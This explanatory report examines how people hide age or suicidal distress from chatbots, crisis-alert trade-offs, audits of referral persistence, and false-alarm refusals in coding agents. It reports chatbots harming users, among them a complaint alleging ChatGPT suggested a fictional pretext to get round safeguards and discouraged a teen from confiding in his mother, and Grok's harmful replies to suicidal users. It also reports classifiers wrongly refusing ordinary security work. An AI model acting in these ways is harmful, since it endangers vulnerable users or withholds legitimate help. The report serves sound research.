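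OpenAI can stop predicting a user's age after one check because someone who has proved she is an adult will stay one, but it has to keep looking for harmful intent. Intent can change within an afternoon, and no record shows what someone will do with an answer. An identity check can show who is asking, but a person who gives their real identity may still have a harmful purpose.

An age check must come at the right time to discourage lying, though. ChatGPT generally asks for proof only after its age prediction has moved someone into the teen mode. A fifteen-year-old who claims to be 19 gets the adult version if the system believes her. If it doesn't, she gets the teen mode, just as she would have if she had told the truth. She therefore risks almost nothing by lying, even though her age can be checked.

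Checking everyone at sign-up would remove that advantage, but in the example above, all 900 million adults would have to prove their age, instead of only the 45 million whom the system wrongly flagged. The check would also apply to the account rather than to whoever is typing. A child who borrows a parent's verified ChatGPT account gets the adult version, and OpenAI no longer runs the age prediction that might have flagged the child.

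### The privacy objection

In Transformer's *Child safety vs privacy*, Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argues that every form of age verification invades privacy. Some adults also lack the necessary documents. Age prediction means most adults don't have to show a document, but it analyses when they use the chatbot and what they discuss. Adults it mistakes for minors still have to verify their age, so Biometric Update, a trade publication, described ChatGPT's system as biometric age verification "in large-language camouflage".

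Companies reply that they collect as little as possible. OpenAI says it receives only a date of birth or an age estimate, never the selfie or the ID, and that Persona deletes the images within seven days. PiunikaWeb reported that Character.AI gave similar assurances and said its age model would settle most cases without further information from users.

Supporters of strict checks think the intrusion is justified. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot, asked US senators in 2025 to require proper age verification. Transformer notes that American law on children's data has in practice let companies accept whatever age a user gives, and that legislators have proposed dozens of stricter rules.

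The promises about selfies and IDs don't cover the chats, which can reveal much more. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and has agreed to sell its platform, with adults' chat histories, to a newly formed company. Infobae reports that a group of American states objects that the contract doesn't oblige the buyer to honour existing privacy policies or requests to delete data. Character.AI says the buyer will keep the platform running and that the sale excludes the accounts and data of under-18s. A judge still has to approve the sale, at a hearing due to begin on 7 December, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*.

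But the company can only exclude the minors it knows about. If a fifteen-year-old registered as an adult and the age model never flagged her as a minor, the company would probably send her chats to the buyer along with the adults'.

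## Hiding genuine distress to avoid crisis interventions

People may hide suicidal thoughts from a chatbot because they expect the conversation to turn stiff or stop if they tell the truth. Teenagers who hide their age usually have a similar motive, since they want to keep something that restrictions would take away. But many people who hide suicidal thoughts are trying to prevent something worse, such as a police visit, a hospital stay, or the shame of having someone know, and some don't want anyone to stop them from killing themselves.

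Researchers know far more about how people hide such thoughts from doctors and therapists than about how they hide them from chatbots.

### Patients who don't tell their therapists

Masking is common in therapy. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy cites two studies by the psychologists Blanchard and Farber. In the first, 31% of therapy clients had lied to or misled their therapist about suicidal thoughts at least once. In the second, 21% did so consistently.

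In *Rates and Reasons for Concealing Suicidal Ideation From Clinicians*, Peterkin, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked 6,770 adults in 12 countries, all of whom had had suicidal thoughts, whether they had ever denied or concealed them from a doctor or clinician. The share who said yes ranged from 7.2% in Taiwan to 48.2% in the United States. People who have never discussed their mental health with a clinician have had little chance to hide anything from one, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that Americans are less candid.

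People also choose whom they tell. *Non-disclosing youth* (McGillivray, Rheinberger and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 513 Australians aged 16 to 25 who had had suicidal thoughts and seen a mental health professional in the past year. Of those who answered the question, 191 (39%) had never told the professional about the thoughts, but 111 of them had told somebody else. The 191 had milder suicidal thoughts on average than those who told the professional, so some of the silence may reflect lower danger, although 54 of the 191 had attempted suicide at some point.

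The way someone asks about suicidal thoughts may also affect whether people admit to them. Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* describes a study in which nearly 60% of the people who reported suicidal thoughts in an app denied them in a telephone interview less than 24 hours later. Such thoughts come and go, so some people may have told the truth both times. The psychologist Joseph Obegi attributes the denials to the way clinicians ask. If he is right, people may type things to a chatbot that they would not say to a person, as long as they don't expect it to react like a clinician.

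### What patients expect to happen

Blanchard and Farber (2018), in *It is never okay to talk about suicide*, asked 66 therapy clients who had hidden suicidal thoughts to explain why in short essays. Seventy per cent feared practical consequences outside therapy, especially involuntary hospitalisation, which they expected even for mild suicidal thoughts. Shame and embarrassment were significant but less important. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if their therapist could reduce or control the threat of hospitalisation.

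Shame may matter more in other groups. In Peterkin and colleagues' study of 12 countries, the most common kind of reason, given by over a third of the people who had concealed their thoughts, was "negative internal experiences", which presumably include shame. A crisis response that removed every threat of hospital would therefore still leave many people with a motive to hide.

Some patients who attempted suicide had also hidden their suicidal thoughts partly because they feared what would happen if they told the truth, according to Psychiatric News' *Study Examines Why Patients May Not Discuss Suicidal Thoughts During Doctor Visits* (2018). *Understanding Why Patients May Not Report Suicidal Ideation* reports interviews with 26 patients whose records at Kaiser Permanente Washington, an American health system, showed that they had denied suicidal thoughts on a standard depression questionnaire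 and attempted suicide within 60 days.

People often don't know what would happen if they disclosed their distress. In *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support*, a student at a university outside her home state said she held back from her counsellor because she was unsure of the local reporting laws. Social media can fill such gaps with other people's experiences. *Why People Conceal Mental Health Problems*, an analysis of TikTok posts, found that 34% presented disclosure as leading to punishment. Nine posts described a hospital stay that followed an honest answer, while 17 expressed a wish to avoid one. A viewer who has never been in hospital can learn from such posts to keep quiet, much as ChatGPT users learn from forums what triggers a switch.

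Blanchard and Farber conclude that clients weigh the risks and benefits of telling the truth, but may exaggerate or misunderstand the consequences. This resembles the best-response model when the user misjudges the rule. One remedy is to explain the rule. In *They’ll Talk About Everything Else… But Suicidal Ideation*, clinicians who treat members of the American military community describe telling clients early on that suicidal thoughts alone don't necessarily lead to hospitalization, and explaining what would. This reassures people who had imagined a lower threshold, but it could also show someone with a definite plan what to leave out.

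Even people who understand the rule can have strong reasons to hide their distress. Psychiatric inpatients know that staff are unlikely to discharge them while they report suicidal thoughts. *A qualitative analysis of suicidal psychiatric inpatients views and expectations* suggests that some may therefore pretend the thoughts have stopped, and that this may contribute to the rise in suicides just after discharge.

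### Promises of confidentiality

A clinician's promise of confidentiality usually has an exception for serious danger. *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (1997) tested the effect of such promises in a randomised trial with 562 pupils at three Californian high schools. The pupils heard a recording of a visit to a doctor, who promised complete confidentiality, promised it with exceptions, or didn't mention it. A promise of either kind raised the share willing to disclose sensitive information from 39% to 46.5%. Of the pupils who heard complete confidentiality promised, 72% would return to the doctor, compared with 62% of those who heard the exceptions. The pupils were reacting to an imaginary visit, and some might behave differently with a real secret.

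The effect may be much larger when the information would go to parents. *Observational research with adolescents* (Ruiz-Canela, Lopez-del Burgo and colleagues, 2013) cites a study of 12- to 17-year-olds in which 8% would report suicidal thoughts to researchers who promised confidentiality, but only 1% to researchers who said they would inform parents. If the two conditions were otherwise alike, the warning deterred seven of every eight teenagers who would have reported such thoughts in confidence. Percentages this small can reflect very few people, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

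In *Exploring Adolescent Experiences with Disclosing Self-Injurious Thoughts and Behaviors Across Settings*, the barrier to disclosure that teenagers named most often was fear that a health care provider would tell a parent. Teenagers whose provider had broken confidentiality without involving them said they were less likely to disclose again. Providers probably break confidentiality more often in severe cases, so the breach may not explain all of this reluctance.

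A teenager whose parents have linked their ChatGPT account to his can similarly avoid an alert to them by not writing about suicide or by using another chatbot.

### A threshold that people stayed below

Knorr and Ammerman (2025), in *Suicide Risk Management in Ecological Momentary Assessment*, measured masking in a setting that resembles a chatbot's detector more closely than a therapy session does. Adults who had recently had suicidal thoughts answered short surveys on their phones three times a day for 30 days. They rated several statements about wanting to die or taking their own life from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very much"), and their ratings triggered two kinds of response:

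- A rating of 2 or more brought up a reminder of crisis resources in the app.
- A rating of 3 or more for active suicidal thoughts led a researcher to try to phone within 12 hours and assess the danger.

Someone whose honest answer was 3 could avoid the call by entering 2, and could avoid the reminder as well by entering 1.

After the 30 days, 81 participants recalled having had suicidal thoughts while filling in a survey. Of these, 48 (59%) said they had understated or hidden the thoughts at least once, and 26 had done so repeatedly. Among those who had considered doing so, 70–80% did not want the researchers to contact them. At least half feared that emergency services would check on them, and about a third feared involuntary hospitalisation.

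The participants had little reason to fear the police or hospital. The researchers had explained beforehand that survey answers alone would never lead them to call emergency services, and none of the 78 risk assessments they completed with 33 people led to police involvement or a hospital stay. Reassurance evidently didn't remove the fear, and the prospect of a phone call was enough to deter many people.

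The 59% is a rough figure. Some people who hid their thoughts in the surveys may not have admitted it afterwards, which would make the true rate higher. Others might have understated their thoughts out of shame even if nobody had phoned, and the study had no comparison group without calls. An earlier study found that only 22% of participants understated their suicidal intent. Knorr and Ammerman think their lower threshold for a call probably contributed to the difference, as the theory of strategic classification would predict.

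The calls seem to have done limited good. When participants had rated their suicidal thoughts higher than usual, their next score averaged 4.95 if they had completed a call in between and 5.22 if they hadn't, on a scale from 4 to 20. Even this small difference may not reflect relief, since someone who has just had an unwanted call might enter a low score to avoid another. Still, about 68% of those who answered the question believed the calls had reduced their suicidal thinking at least slightly.

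Three months later, Knorr and Ammerman asked participants what would have made them more comfortable reporting suicidal thoughts. Of the 43 who gave a usable answer, 23 said they would be fully comfortable only without certain safety procedures, such as the calls or a possible police visit. Three said that knowing someone would check on them had made it easier to be honest.

### What chatbot users report

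Chatbot users can hide distress by leaving out a sentence, though they have no 1-to-5 scale on which to understate it. Three studies of people who use AI when distressed suggest why they might do this, but none measured how often it happens.

The largest of these studies, *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used a chatbot for emotional support. About half had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. When asked why they had turned to AI instead of a person, 62% said they didn't want to burden or worry anyone, 53% feared judgement or misunderstanding, and 21% feared what might happen if they told a professional. One participant, who cares for a husband with Alzheimer's disease, explained that nobody could watch him if she were hospitalised. Lack of treatment was rarely the whole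 explanation, since 71% were already in therapy or taking psychiatric medication.

*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) found similar motives in written testimonies from 53 people who had used AI during a mental health crisis. A third feared that people would judge them, and about a quarter did not want to be a burden. Only four described active suicidal thoughts, so the testimonies are mostly about other crises, such as a bereavement or a fight with a partner.

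Many of these people were hiding their distress from other people but telling the chatbot, partly because it wouldn't judge them, worry or send anyone to their door. If it started to do any of those things, they would plausibly have the same reasons to hide their distress from it, but neither study tested this.

None of Ajmani and colleagues' 53 respondents reported contacting a helpline after talking to the chatbot, even when it kept recommending one. One became frustrated with the repeated suggestion and went to sleep. Another wanted to know about her own condition but asked how to tell whether a 41-year-old woman had undiagnosed bipolar disorder. That looks like masking, but she didn't explain her wording, and people often phrase health questions this way in a search engine.

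*Beyond the Single Turn*, the study of refusals presented at the 2026 FAccT conference, surveyed 21 mental health professionals and 32 users, 13 of whom had met a refusal. The researchers then interviewed six users and ten professionals. One user was wary of the 988 crisis line because a call can bring police to the caller's home, and because the line had once checked her location. A chatbot that refers her to 988 is sending her to a service she regards as a threat. Another user switched to Google's Gemini after ChatGPT refused to discuss religious practices that she relied on for her wellbeing. If people in danger do the same, the first chatbot can no longer detect their distress.

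The study's clearest description of masking came from a therapist talking about her clients. She said that when she has to act on a client's suicidal intent, some clients feel she has broken their trust and decide to tell her nothing more. She can often repair the relationship afterwards, but she doubted that an AI could. Her account shows how an intervention can discourage later disclosure, though chatbot users may not respond in the same way.

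Varadarajan and colleagues also asked their participants to rank six possible replies to someone who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts. Three replies continued the conversation, and three offered crisis resources or a connection to a human. Positive scores, up to a maximum of 3, meant a preference for resources or a human. The average was 1.30 among people without suicidal thoughts in the past year, 0.54 among those with such thoughts, and 0.07 among those with two or more signs of high risk. The highest-risk group was therefore the least keen on escalation, though on average it was indifferent rather than opposed. Participants were sharply divided on whether the chatbot should connect the user to a human immediately, with about 22% ranking this reply first and 25% ranking it last.

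These rankings are about a hypothetical message, so a person's opinion of escalation may not predict whether they would hide their thoughts when in distress.

### Sophie Rottenberg and Adam Raine

Two deaths in 2025 have shaped much of the public debate, but neither is a simple case of a user hiding distress from a chatbot.

Sophie Rottenberg, who was 29, told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts for months. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, described the conversations in a New York Times essay that August. Rottenberg had set up the chatbot to act as a therapist called Harry, and she told it that she was not being truthful with her human therapist. It urged her to seek professional help, and about two months before her death she told her parents that she was suicidal. Reiley suspects that her daughter held back from the therapist because a therapist might have sent her to hospital.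 She doesn't hold the chatbot responsible for the death, but thinks it made the severity of her daughter's distress easier to hide. She also asks whether it should have been able to report the danger to someone.

A chatbot's distress detector would almost certainly have caught what Rottenberg wrote, so better detection alone would not have helped her. An alert might have helped, but if she hid her distress from her therapist because she feared the consequences, she might also have hidden it from a chatbot that could raise an alarm. Her family can't know whether an alert would have helped her or kept her silent.

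*Suicide, Secrecy, and ChatGPT* (Speaking of Suicide, 2025) describes a suicide note that its author wrote at 25 and that the author's parents never had reason to read. The note assured them that there had been nothing to notice, because their child had deliberately kept the plan secret. People can hide suicidal thoughts from those who know them best, and a chatbot can judge only by their words.

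Adam Raine, the sixteen-year-old whose parents are suing OpenAI, sometimes hid his distress more directly. OpenAI argued in its November 2025 response to the lawsuit that he had got around its safeguards by describing his questions as fictional or academic, and that ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times. His parents say in their complaint that ChatGPT gave him the idea of claiming a fictional purpose by offering to discuss the subject if he was asking as a writer. They also allege that it once advised him against confiding in his mother.

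According to the complaint, OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. If so, the pretext didn't hide his distress from the system. The scores were high enough for a strong response, but they didn't lead the system to end the conversations or bring in another person. The two sides' accounts are partly compatible, since a teenager can give a false reason for one question and openly describe his despair in another.

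### Whether stronger intervention saves lives

Some people conclude from such deaths that chatbots should do more than recommend a helpline. A person in a crisis may be unable or unwilling to make a call, while an alert brings help without requiring them to act. Most of the professionals in *Beyond the Single Turn* supported referring users to human care despite the drawbacks, and one suggested that a service provider could phone users who seem to be at risk. One user was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help but later decided it had been right. OpenAI already goes further than a referral by alerting trusted contacts.

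Others fear that stronger interventions will teach people to hide their distress. *When the clinician becomes the manager* argues that patients reasonably stop being honest when they discover that honesty leads to hospital or surveillance. They may stay in treatment, complete a safety plan and seem cooperative while hiding their intent, so the clinician feels reassured just when the danger is greatest. The paper relies partly on Blanchard and Farber's study of 66 clients, which shows that this fear is real but not how many people would have been safer without the threat of hospital.

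Both sides could be right about the facts they emphasise. Suppose 1,000 people in danger talk to a chatbot. If it only refers people to a helpline, 600 disclose their suicidal thoughts, and the referral prevents an attempt in 5 of every 100 cases. If it can also alert someone, only 400 disclose them.

| | Referral only | Referral and alert |
|---|---|---|
| People who disclose | 600 | 400 |
| Attempts prevented per 100 disclosures | 5 | 7.5 |
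| Attempts prevented in total | 30 | 30 |

The alert prevents as many attempts as a referral if it makes each disclosure 1.5 times as likely to prevent one. If it prevented 10 attempts per 100 disclosures, it would prevent 40 in total, so it would save lives even though it had deterred a third of the people who would otherwise have disclosed. In general, if disclosure falls by some factor, the effect per disclosure must rise by at least the same factor. If alerts to parents reduced disclosure from 8% to 1%, as in the study that Ruiz-Canela and colleagues cite, an alert would have to prevent eight times as many attempts per disclosure as a referral does, which few interventions could achieve.

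The table leaves out some effects of masking and of alerts. People who mask their distress may still get some comfort from the conversation, but the chatbot may give them information that it would have withheld if they had disclosed their distress. Alerts can do harm, for example when police come to the home of someone who was not in danger, or when a message reaches the parent whose behaviour caused the distress.

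The dispute depends largely on how much an alert reduces disclosure and how much it helps people who still disclose, neither of which is known. The number of crises a chatbot detects doesn't measure either effect, because it falls both when fewer people are in danger and when more of those in danger hide their distress.

A randomised trial could measure the net effect of alerts on suicide attempts. Researchers would recruit people with past suicidal thoughts through channels other than the chatbot, so that the sample included those who mask their distress, and randomly assign them to a version with or without alerts. Participants would be told which version they had, since people adapt to the consequences they expect. Researchers would then use hospital records and follow-up interviews to compare suicide attempts across the two whole groups, including people the chatbot never flagged. If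 2% of participants would normally attempt suicide within a year and alerts reduced this to 1.5%, the trial would need about 11,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is large for a psychiatric trial, but small for a company whose own estimates imply that more than a million users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

Comparing users who have named a trusted contact with users who haven't would be easier but misleading. The people who volunteer for alerts probably fear them least, and having someone to name may itself protect those users.

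Researchers could measure the effect on disclosure sooner and with far fewer people by copying Knorr and Ammerman's method. An independent group could ask users anonymously, some weeks after their conversations, whether they had hidden or played down suicidal thoughts and what they had feared. If OpenAI introduced a new kind of alert in some regions before others, the same survey in both sets of regions would show whether masking increased where the alerts began.

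## What happens when a user denies the detected state or changes the subject

A user whose message has triggered a crisis response may reply that she is fine, turn down the help, or ask about something else. She may be correcting a false alarm, or she may be hiding suicidal thoughts because she dislikes the response. Whether the system goes back to responding normally depends partly on how long it keeps a record of what it detected.

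### How long a warning lasts

The simplest system scores the risk in each message separately. "I'm fine, can you help me with a recipe?" scores close to zero, so the user gets an ordinary reply, even if the system flagged her previous message. This limits a false alarm to one reply, but it also lets a user who is in danger mask it in one sentence. She doesn't have to lie, because changing the subject works just as well.

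ChatGPT's safety routing in 2025 made a new decision for each message but took the earlier conversation into account, so it could have flagged the recipe question because of what came before it. Designers can choose how long a switch lasts separately from how much text the detector reads.

A system can also keep offering help for the rest of the conversation. According to *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026), when Google's Gemini detects a potential suicide or self-harm crisis, it shows a one-touch link to a hotline, and the option to seek professional help stays visible until the chat ends. A user who was never in danger can ignore a link more easily than a refusal.

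Warnings can fade gradually, too. Suppose a message scores 0.9, the threshold is 0.5, and all later messages are harmless. The switch stays on for five more messages if the system keeps 90% of the score from one message to the next, and for 58 if it keeps 99%.

Ideally, a detector would treat a denial as evidence but not proof. In the earlier example of 100,000 users, about 12% of those flagged were suicidal. Suppose half of the suicidal users deny being suicidal, compared with 80% of those flagged by mistake. A denial then lowers the chance that a flagged user is suicidal from 12% to about 8%, which is still about fifty times the rate among all users. If both groups are equally likely to change the subject, doing so leaves the chance at 12%. A denial that explains what triggered the flag can be stronger evidence. For example, if a user says she was quoting a song, the system can compare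 her message with the lyrics.

An account-level record lasts longest and can do the most damage when it is wrong. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of conversations and each flag stays on the account for the next 50. If the errors were independent, about 39% of regular users who had never been in danger would have a false flag at any given time. False alarms probably cluster among certain users, so fewer people would be flagged, but a novelist who often writes about suicide might be flagged almost all the time.

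OpenAI reduces this problem by keeping ChatGPT's safety summaries for only a limited time. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without them, which suggests that a mistaken summary would do little harm when a user asks for a recipe. Harm is more likely when the user asks about the maximum dose of a painkiller. When OpenAI announced the summaries, it did not say whether users could read or correct them.

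When testers for Common Sense Media's 2026 assessment *Claude* disclosed suicidal thoughts and then pushed back or changed the subject, Anthropic's Claude stayed cautious within that chat. But in a new chat, it gave detailed information about harmful substances that it had just refused to give. The testers found such gaps even with Claude's memory features on. Users could also edit or delete what Claude had stored about them, which lets them correct mistakes but also lets a teenager remove their age.

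### Ten refusals of help

Many safety tests look only at a chatbot's first reply to a disclosure. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, tested what happens next. In September 2026 they ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies, 150 with each. Every conversation had three stages:

1. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts at one of three levels of severity: a passive wish to be dead, active thoughts of suicide, or an intention to act.
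2. When the chatbot recommended outside help, the user politely declined, for example by saying she would rather keep talking to the chatbot. If it recommended help again, she declined again, up to ten times.
3. The user asked to talk about something else and sent ten lines about medieval history, whatever the chatbot replied.

The second stage ended at the first reply without a referral. Nepal and colleagues defined *persistence* as the number of refusals after which the chatbot still recommended outside help. They counted any suggestion to contact a person or service, or to be near someone, as a referral.

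All 2,550 conversations contained a referral, 99.7% of them in the first reply. A test of only the first reply would have found almost no difference between the chatbots, but they differed greatly in persistence. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help through an average of 9.94 refusals, while the average for Claude Opus 5.5 was only 0.01. Eight chatbots stopped making referrals after the user refused once in at least half of their conversations, while 27% of all conversations still contained a referral after the tenth refusal. Companies' flagship models were among both the most and the least persistent.

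Severity made less difference than the choice of chatbot. Mean persistence was 3.0 refusals after a passive wish to be dead, 3.3 after active thoughts and 4.3 after an intention to act. Severity had a clearer effect after the user changed the subject. Chatbots then brought up outside help again in 40% of the conversations that began with a passive wish and 68% of those that began with an intention to act.

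Nepal and colleagues tested two consecutive versions of each of five chatbots, and the newer version persisted less in every pair. Persistence fell by about half in the two OpenAI pairs. It fell from 9.94 to 9.33 in the Gemini pair, partly because some replies from the newer version were blank. In both Claude pairs, the older version's persistence was already close to zero. The audit can't show why persistence fell.

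The persistence count ended at the first reply without a referral, so a chatbot with low persistence may still have raised the matter again later. Claude Opus 5.5 almost never repeated its referral after the user first refused it, but it mentioned outside help again in 76% of conversations after the user changed the subject.

### Referrals and safety questions

In the audit, chatbots sometimes kept checking whether someone was safe without recommending a hotline again, and sometimes recommended one repeatedly without checking.

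| Chatbot | Still referring after ten refusals (% of conversations) | Asked about safety after a refusal (% of replies) | Referred again after the subject changed (% of conversations) | Asked about safety after the subject changed (% of replies) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3 | 2.0 | 99.3 | 0.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 91.3 | 11.0 | 82.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.0 | 97.0 | 89.3 | 90.7 |
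| ChatGPT default model | 0.0 | 98.4 | 34.0 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0 | 83.5 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 76.0 | 22.7 |

Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help but hardly ever asked whether the user was safe. After a refusal, Claude Opus 5.5 always asked whether the user was safe but almost always stopped recommending help. Across all 17 chatbots, how persistently a chatbot recommended help was unrelated to how often it asked about safety after the subject changed.

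Changing the subject is often a much better way to avoid safety questions than declining help. Replies from ChatGPT's default model included a safety question 98.4% of the time after the user declined help, but only 1.6% of the time once the user had moved on to medieval history. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the figure at that stage was still 90.7%. Repeated questions may help a user who is in danger, but a user the model had misunderstood would get them in almost every reply about medieval history.

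Of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek outside help, only 173 (2.0%) asked why she was refusing. She might fear a police visit, be unable to afford a therapist or have already had a bad call with a hotline, and without the reason, a chatbot can't suggest anything that fits her situation better.

Chatbots that were quicker to stop recommending help were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. This finding is less certain than the others because it depends on a language model's subjective judgement. That model flagged this behaviour in 35% of 200 sampled replies, while three other models flagged it in 15–28% of the replies they could code.

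Nepal and colleagues' simulated user had no age or history, and declined in the same words every time. Real people may hesitate, explain themselves or change their minds. The scripted user also never said she was fine or had been joking, so the audit covers refusing help and changing the subject but not denying the state.

The researchers also accessed the models directly, without the instructions and safety layers that consumer apps may add. On Claude.ai, for example, Anthropic uses a separate classifier that can display a banner with crisis resources. This may be one reason Common Sense Media found that Claude kept directing users towards help, although its tests also used earlier models. Above all, the audit measured what chatbots wrote, not what happened to people who read it, so it can't show whether a persistence of 9.94 is better for people in danger than 0.01.

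### Repeating a refusal word for word

Chatbots can also persist in refusing a request. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, simulated 2,980 conversations between five models and users who mostly made excuses for theft or other misconduct. One recurring failure was *refusal looping*, in which the chatbot repeats the same disclaimer word for word while the user keeps arguing. Deng and colleagues call the result an "interactional dead end" and recommend following a refusal with what they call repair, such as acknowledging the user's view or suggesting something else the chatbot can do.

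The advice is plausible, but the study doesn't show that repetition makes people angry. In half of the conversations, the simulated users followed a preset schedule that made them angrier whatever the chatbot said. The escalation raised the share of GPT-4o's conversations with at least one failure of any kind from 64% to 77%. The models tested, including GPT-4o, were also old by 2026, and the scenarios weren't about suicide disclosures.

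Literal repetition may be less common in newer models. In Nepal and colleagues' audit, Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote 1,491 non-blank replies to users who had refused help, and no two were identical. But users still got the same recommendation each time, and rewording it doesn't address their reasons for refusing.

### Recognising danger and still responding badly

A reply may be harmful even if the system recognises a crisis and the user doesn't deny it. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 960 simulated 20-turn conversations with four general chatbots, the companion app Replika and three Character.AI characters. The simulated users either had suicidal thoughts or were planning suicide. A language model judged whether each reply recognised the danger and whether it contained any of nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as encouraging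 a plan or discouraging contact with other people.

Grok 4.3 recognised the risk in 85% of conversations, but 82.5% of its conversations contained at least five instances of harmful behaviour, compared with 16.7% for GPT-5.5 and 10% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the simulated user was planning suicide, all of Grok's conversations contained at least five. The companion apps recognised the risk in 44–58% of conversations, and more than three-quarters of their conversations reached five instances. They were often warm, but provided far fewer crisis referrals than the general chatbots.

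Among the general chatbots, recognising the crisis was only weakly associated with fewer harmful replies. A chatbot that rarely misses a crisis can therefore still respond dangerously, and a longer memory would not fix that problem.

The exact rates are less reliable than the general finding. The conversations were judged by GPT-5.4, which comes from the same company as one of the safest systems tested. Six experts reviewed the definitions of harmful behaviour but did not check GPT-5.4's verdicts. Liao and colleagues also warn that GPT-5.4 may have been more sensitive to explicit talk of planning, which could explain part of the increase for Grok.

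### Whether to persist or accept a refusal

The main argument for persisting is that people in danger often decline help at first. Nepal and colleagues cite research showing that most people who see a crisis line while searching online about suicide don't call it, and that people with more severe symptoms tend to be less willing to seek help. A chatbot that stops after one refusal may therefore fail the people who need help most. Suicide-prevention courses teach laypeople to raise the subject openly, persuade the person to accept help and connect them with someone who can provide it. On this view, a chatbot that offers endless conversation instead may become a substitute for that help.

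People may also resent an intervention less over time. *Beyond the Single Turn* surveyed users and mental health professionals, who rated chatbot refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. The average rating was 3.49 for short-term effects and 4.07 for long-term effects, so participants expected the harm to fade but not much benefit to follow. Most of the ratings were about other people's cases.

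One argument for respecting a refusal is that users have information the detector lacks. If most flagged users are false alarms, most of those who say they're fine are telling the truth. Even someone in real distress may have good reasons to reject a particular service. Anthropic wants Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and avoid paternalism, while showing that it cares about them having other sources of support. Its tests of longer conversations check whether Claude offers resources without being overbearing. The Decoder reports that Anthropic uses "always recommend professional help" as an example of a rigid rule that can backfire.

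There is also a practical argument for respecting a refusal, because repeated referrals, like unwanted alerts, may drive users to another chatbot or teach them to hide their distress.

These positions conflict less if a chatbot can persist without repeating the referral. Someone who declines a hotline has rejected one kind of help but hasn't said the danger has passed. The chatbot can stop recommending the hotline but leave a link visible, ask what is keeping her from calling, and continue to withhold dangerous information. If she has said she intends to act today, there is a strong case for urging her again to contact someone, even if it might annoy her. If she made an ambiguous remark and then gave a believable explanation, one more question is probably enough.

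## Honest users who leave out context after a false alarm

After a false alarm, a user with nothing to hide may decide to tell the chatbot less next time. This kind of adaptation happens in four steps:

1. A harmless user gives the chatbot true and relevant context.
2. Something in that context triggers a behaviour switch.
3. The user guesses which word or fact was responsible.
4. Next time she leaves it out, and the chatbot answers with less information.

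### A stolen login

Suppose a man who runs a small online shop discovers that a thief has copied a customer's login token. A website gives the browser a token when someone logs in, so they don't have to type their password on every page. Anyone with a copy can use the account. This shop's tokens have a fixed expiry date, 30 days after the website issues them.

The owner tells a coding assistant about the theft and asks what to do. A detector for cyber misuse flags his message, and he gets a refusal. He decides that mentioning the theft caused the refusal, so he opens a new chat and asks only how to make logins expire sooner. He gets an answer straight away.

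| Advice | If he mentions the theft | If he leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel every existing token, so that all customers have to log in again | Yes, first | No |
| Find out how the token leaked and close the gap | Yes | No |
| Check what the thief did in the account and warn the customer | Yes | No |
| Give new tokens a shorter life | Yes, last | Yes |

The second answer is correct, but it protects only future logins. If the thief copied the token two days after the website issued it, the copy will work for another 28 days. The answer doesn't mention this, so the owner may think he has solved the problem. He has also learned that he can get an answer by leaving out the theft.

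An assistant could sometimes learn the missing fact. A coding agent that reads the shop's files might notice the theft in the logs, and a chatbot might ask why he wants shorter logins. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 tends to ask about the purpose of a request earlier in a conversation than previous models did. That finding concerns potentially harmful requests, though, and his second question looks ordinary.

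The owner may also leave out more than he needs to. Perhaps the detector reacted to a single word, and he could have told the rest of the story without triggering it again. Since he can't see what it reacted to, his surest way to get an answer is to drop the whole story, which also loses the most information.

### False alarms in OpenAI's Codex

Many false alarms are public because software developers who use OpenAI's coding agent Codex report its faults on the code-sharing site GitHub. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), a blog post from April, lists harmless work that reportedly triggered the cyber classifier, including login code, tests of a program's own security and a machine-learning competition entry. One developer had been doing routine user-interface work and had written nothing about security.

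According to Vaughan (2026), in *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, there were at least ten substantial reports of false alarms in the few months up to July. Many came from people who protect or maintain computer systems, whose normal vocabulary overlaps with an attacker's. After an update that month, the component that reviews Codex's actions reportedly mistook ordinary uploads to private code repositories for data theft, and OpenAI reversed the update within four days. In late August, *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (Vaughan, 2026) still described false alarms as an ongoing problem and linked them to common programming words. Vaughan doesn't have inside knowledge of the classifier, so the reports are better evidence that false alarms happened than of what caused them.

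According to a post on the forum Hacker News, *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?*, one developer noticed in February that Codex had become slower and felt different, switched on its logs and found that GPT-5.2 was answering instead of the newer model. Other developers filed reports, and OpenAI staff replied to at least one that the report would help them tune the classifier.

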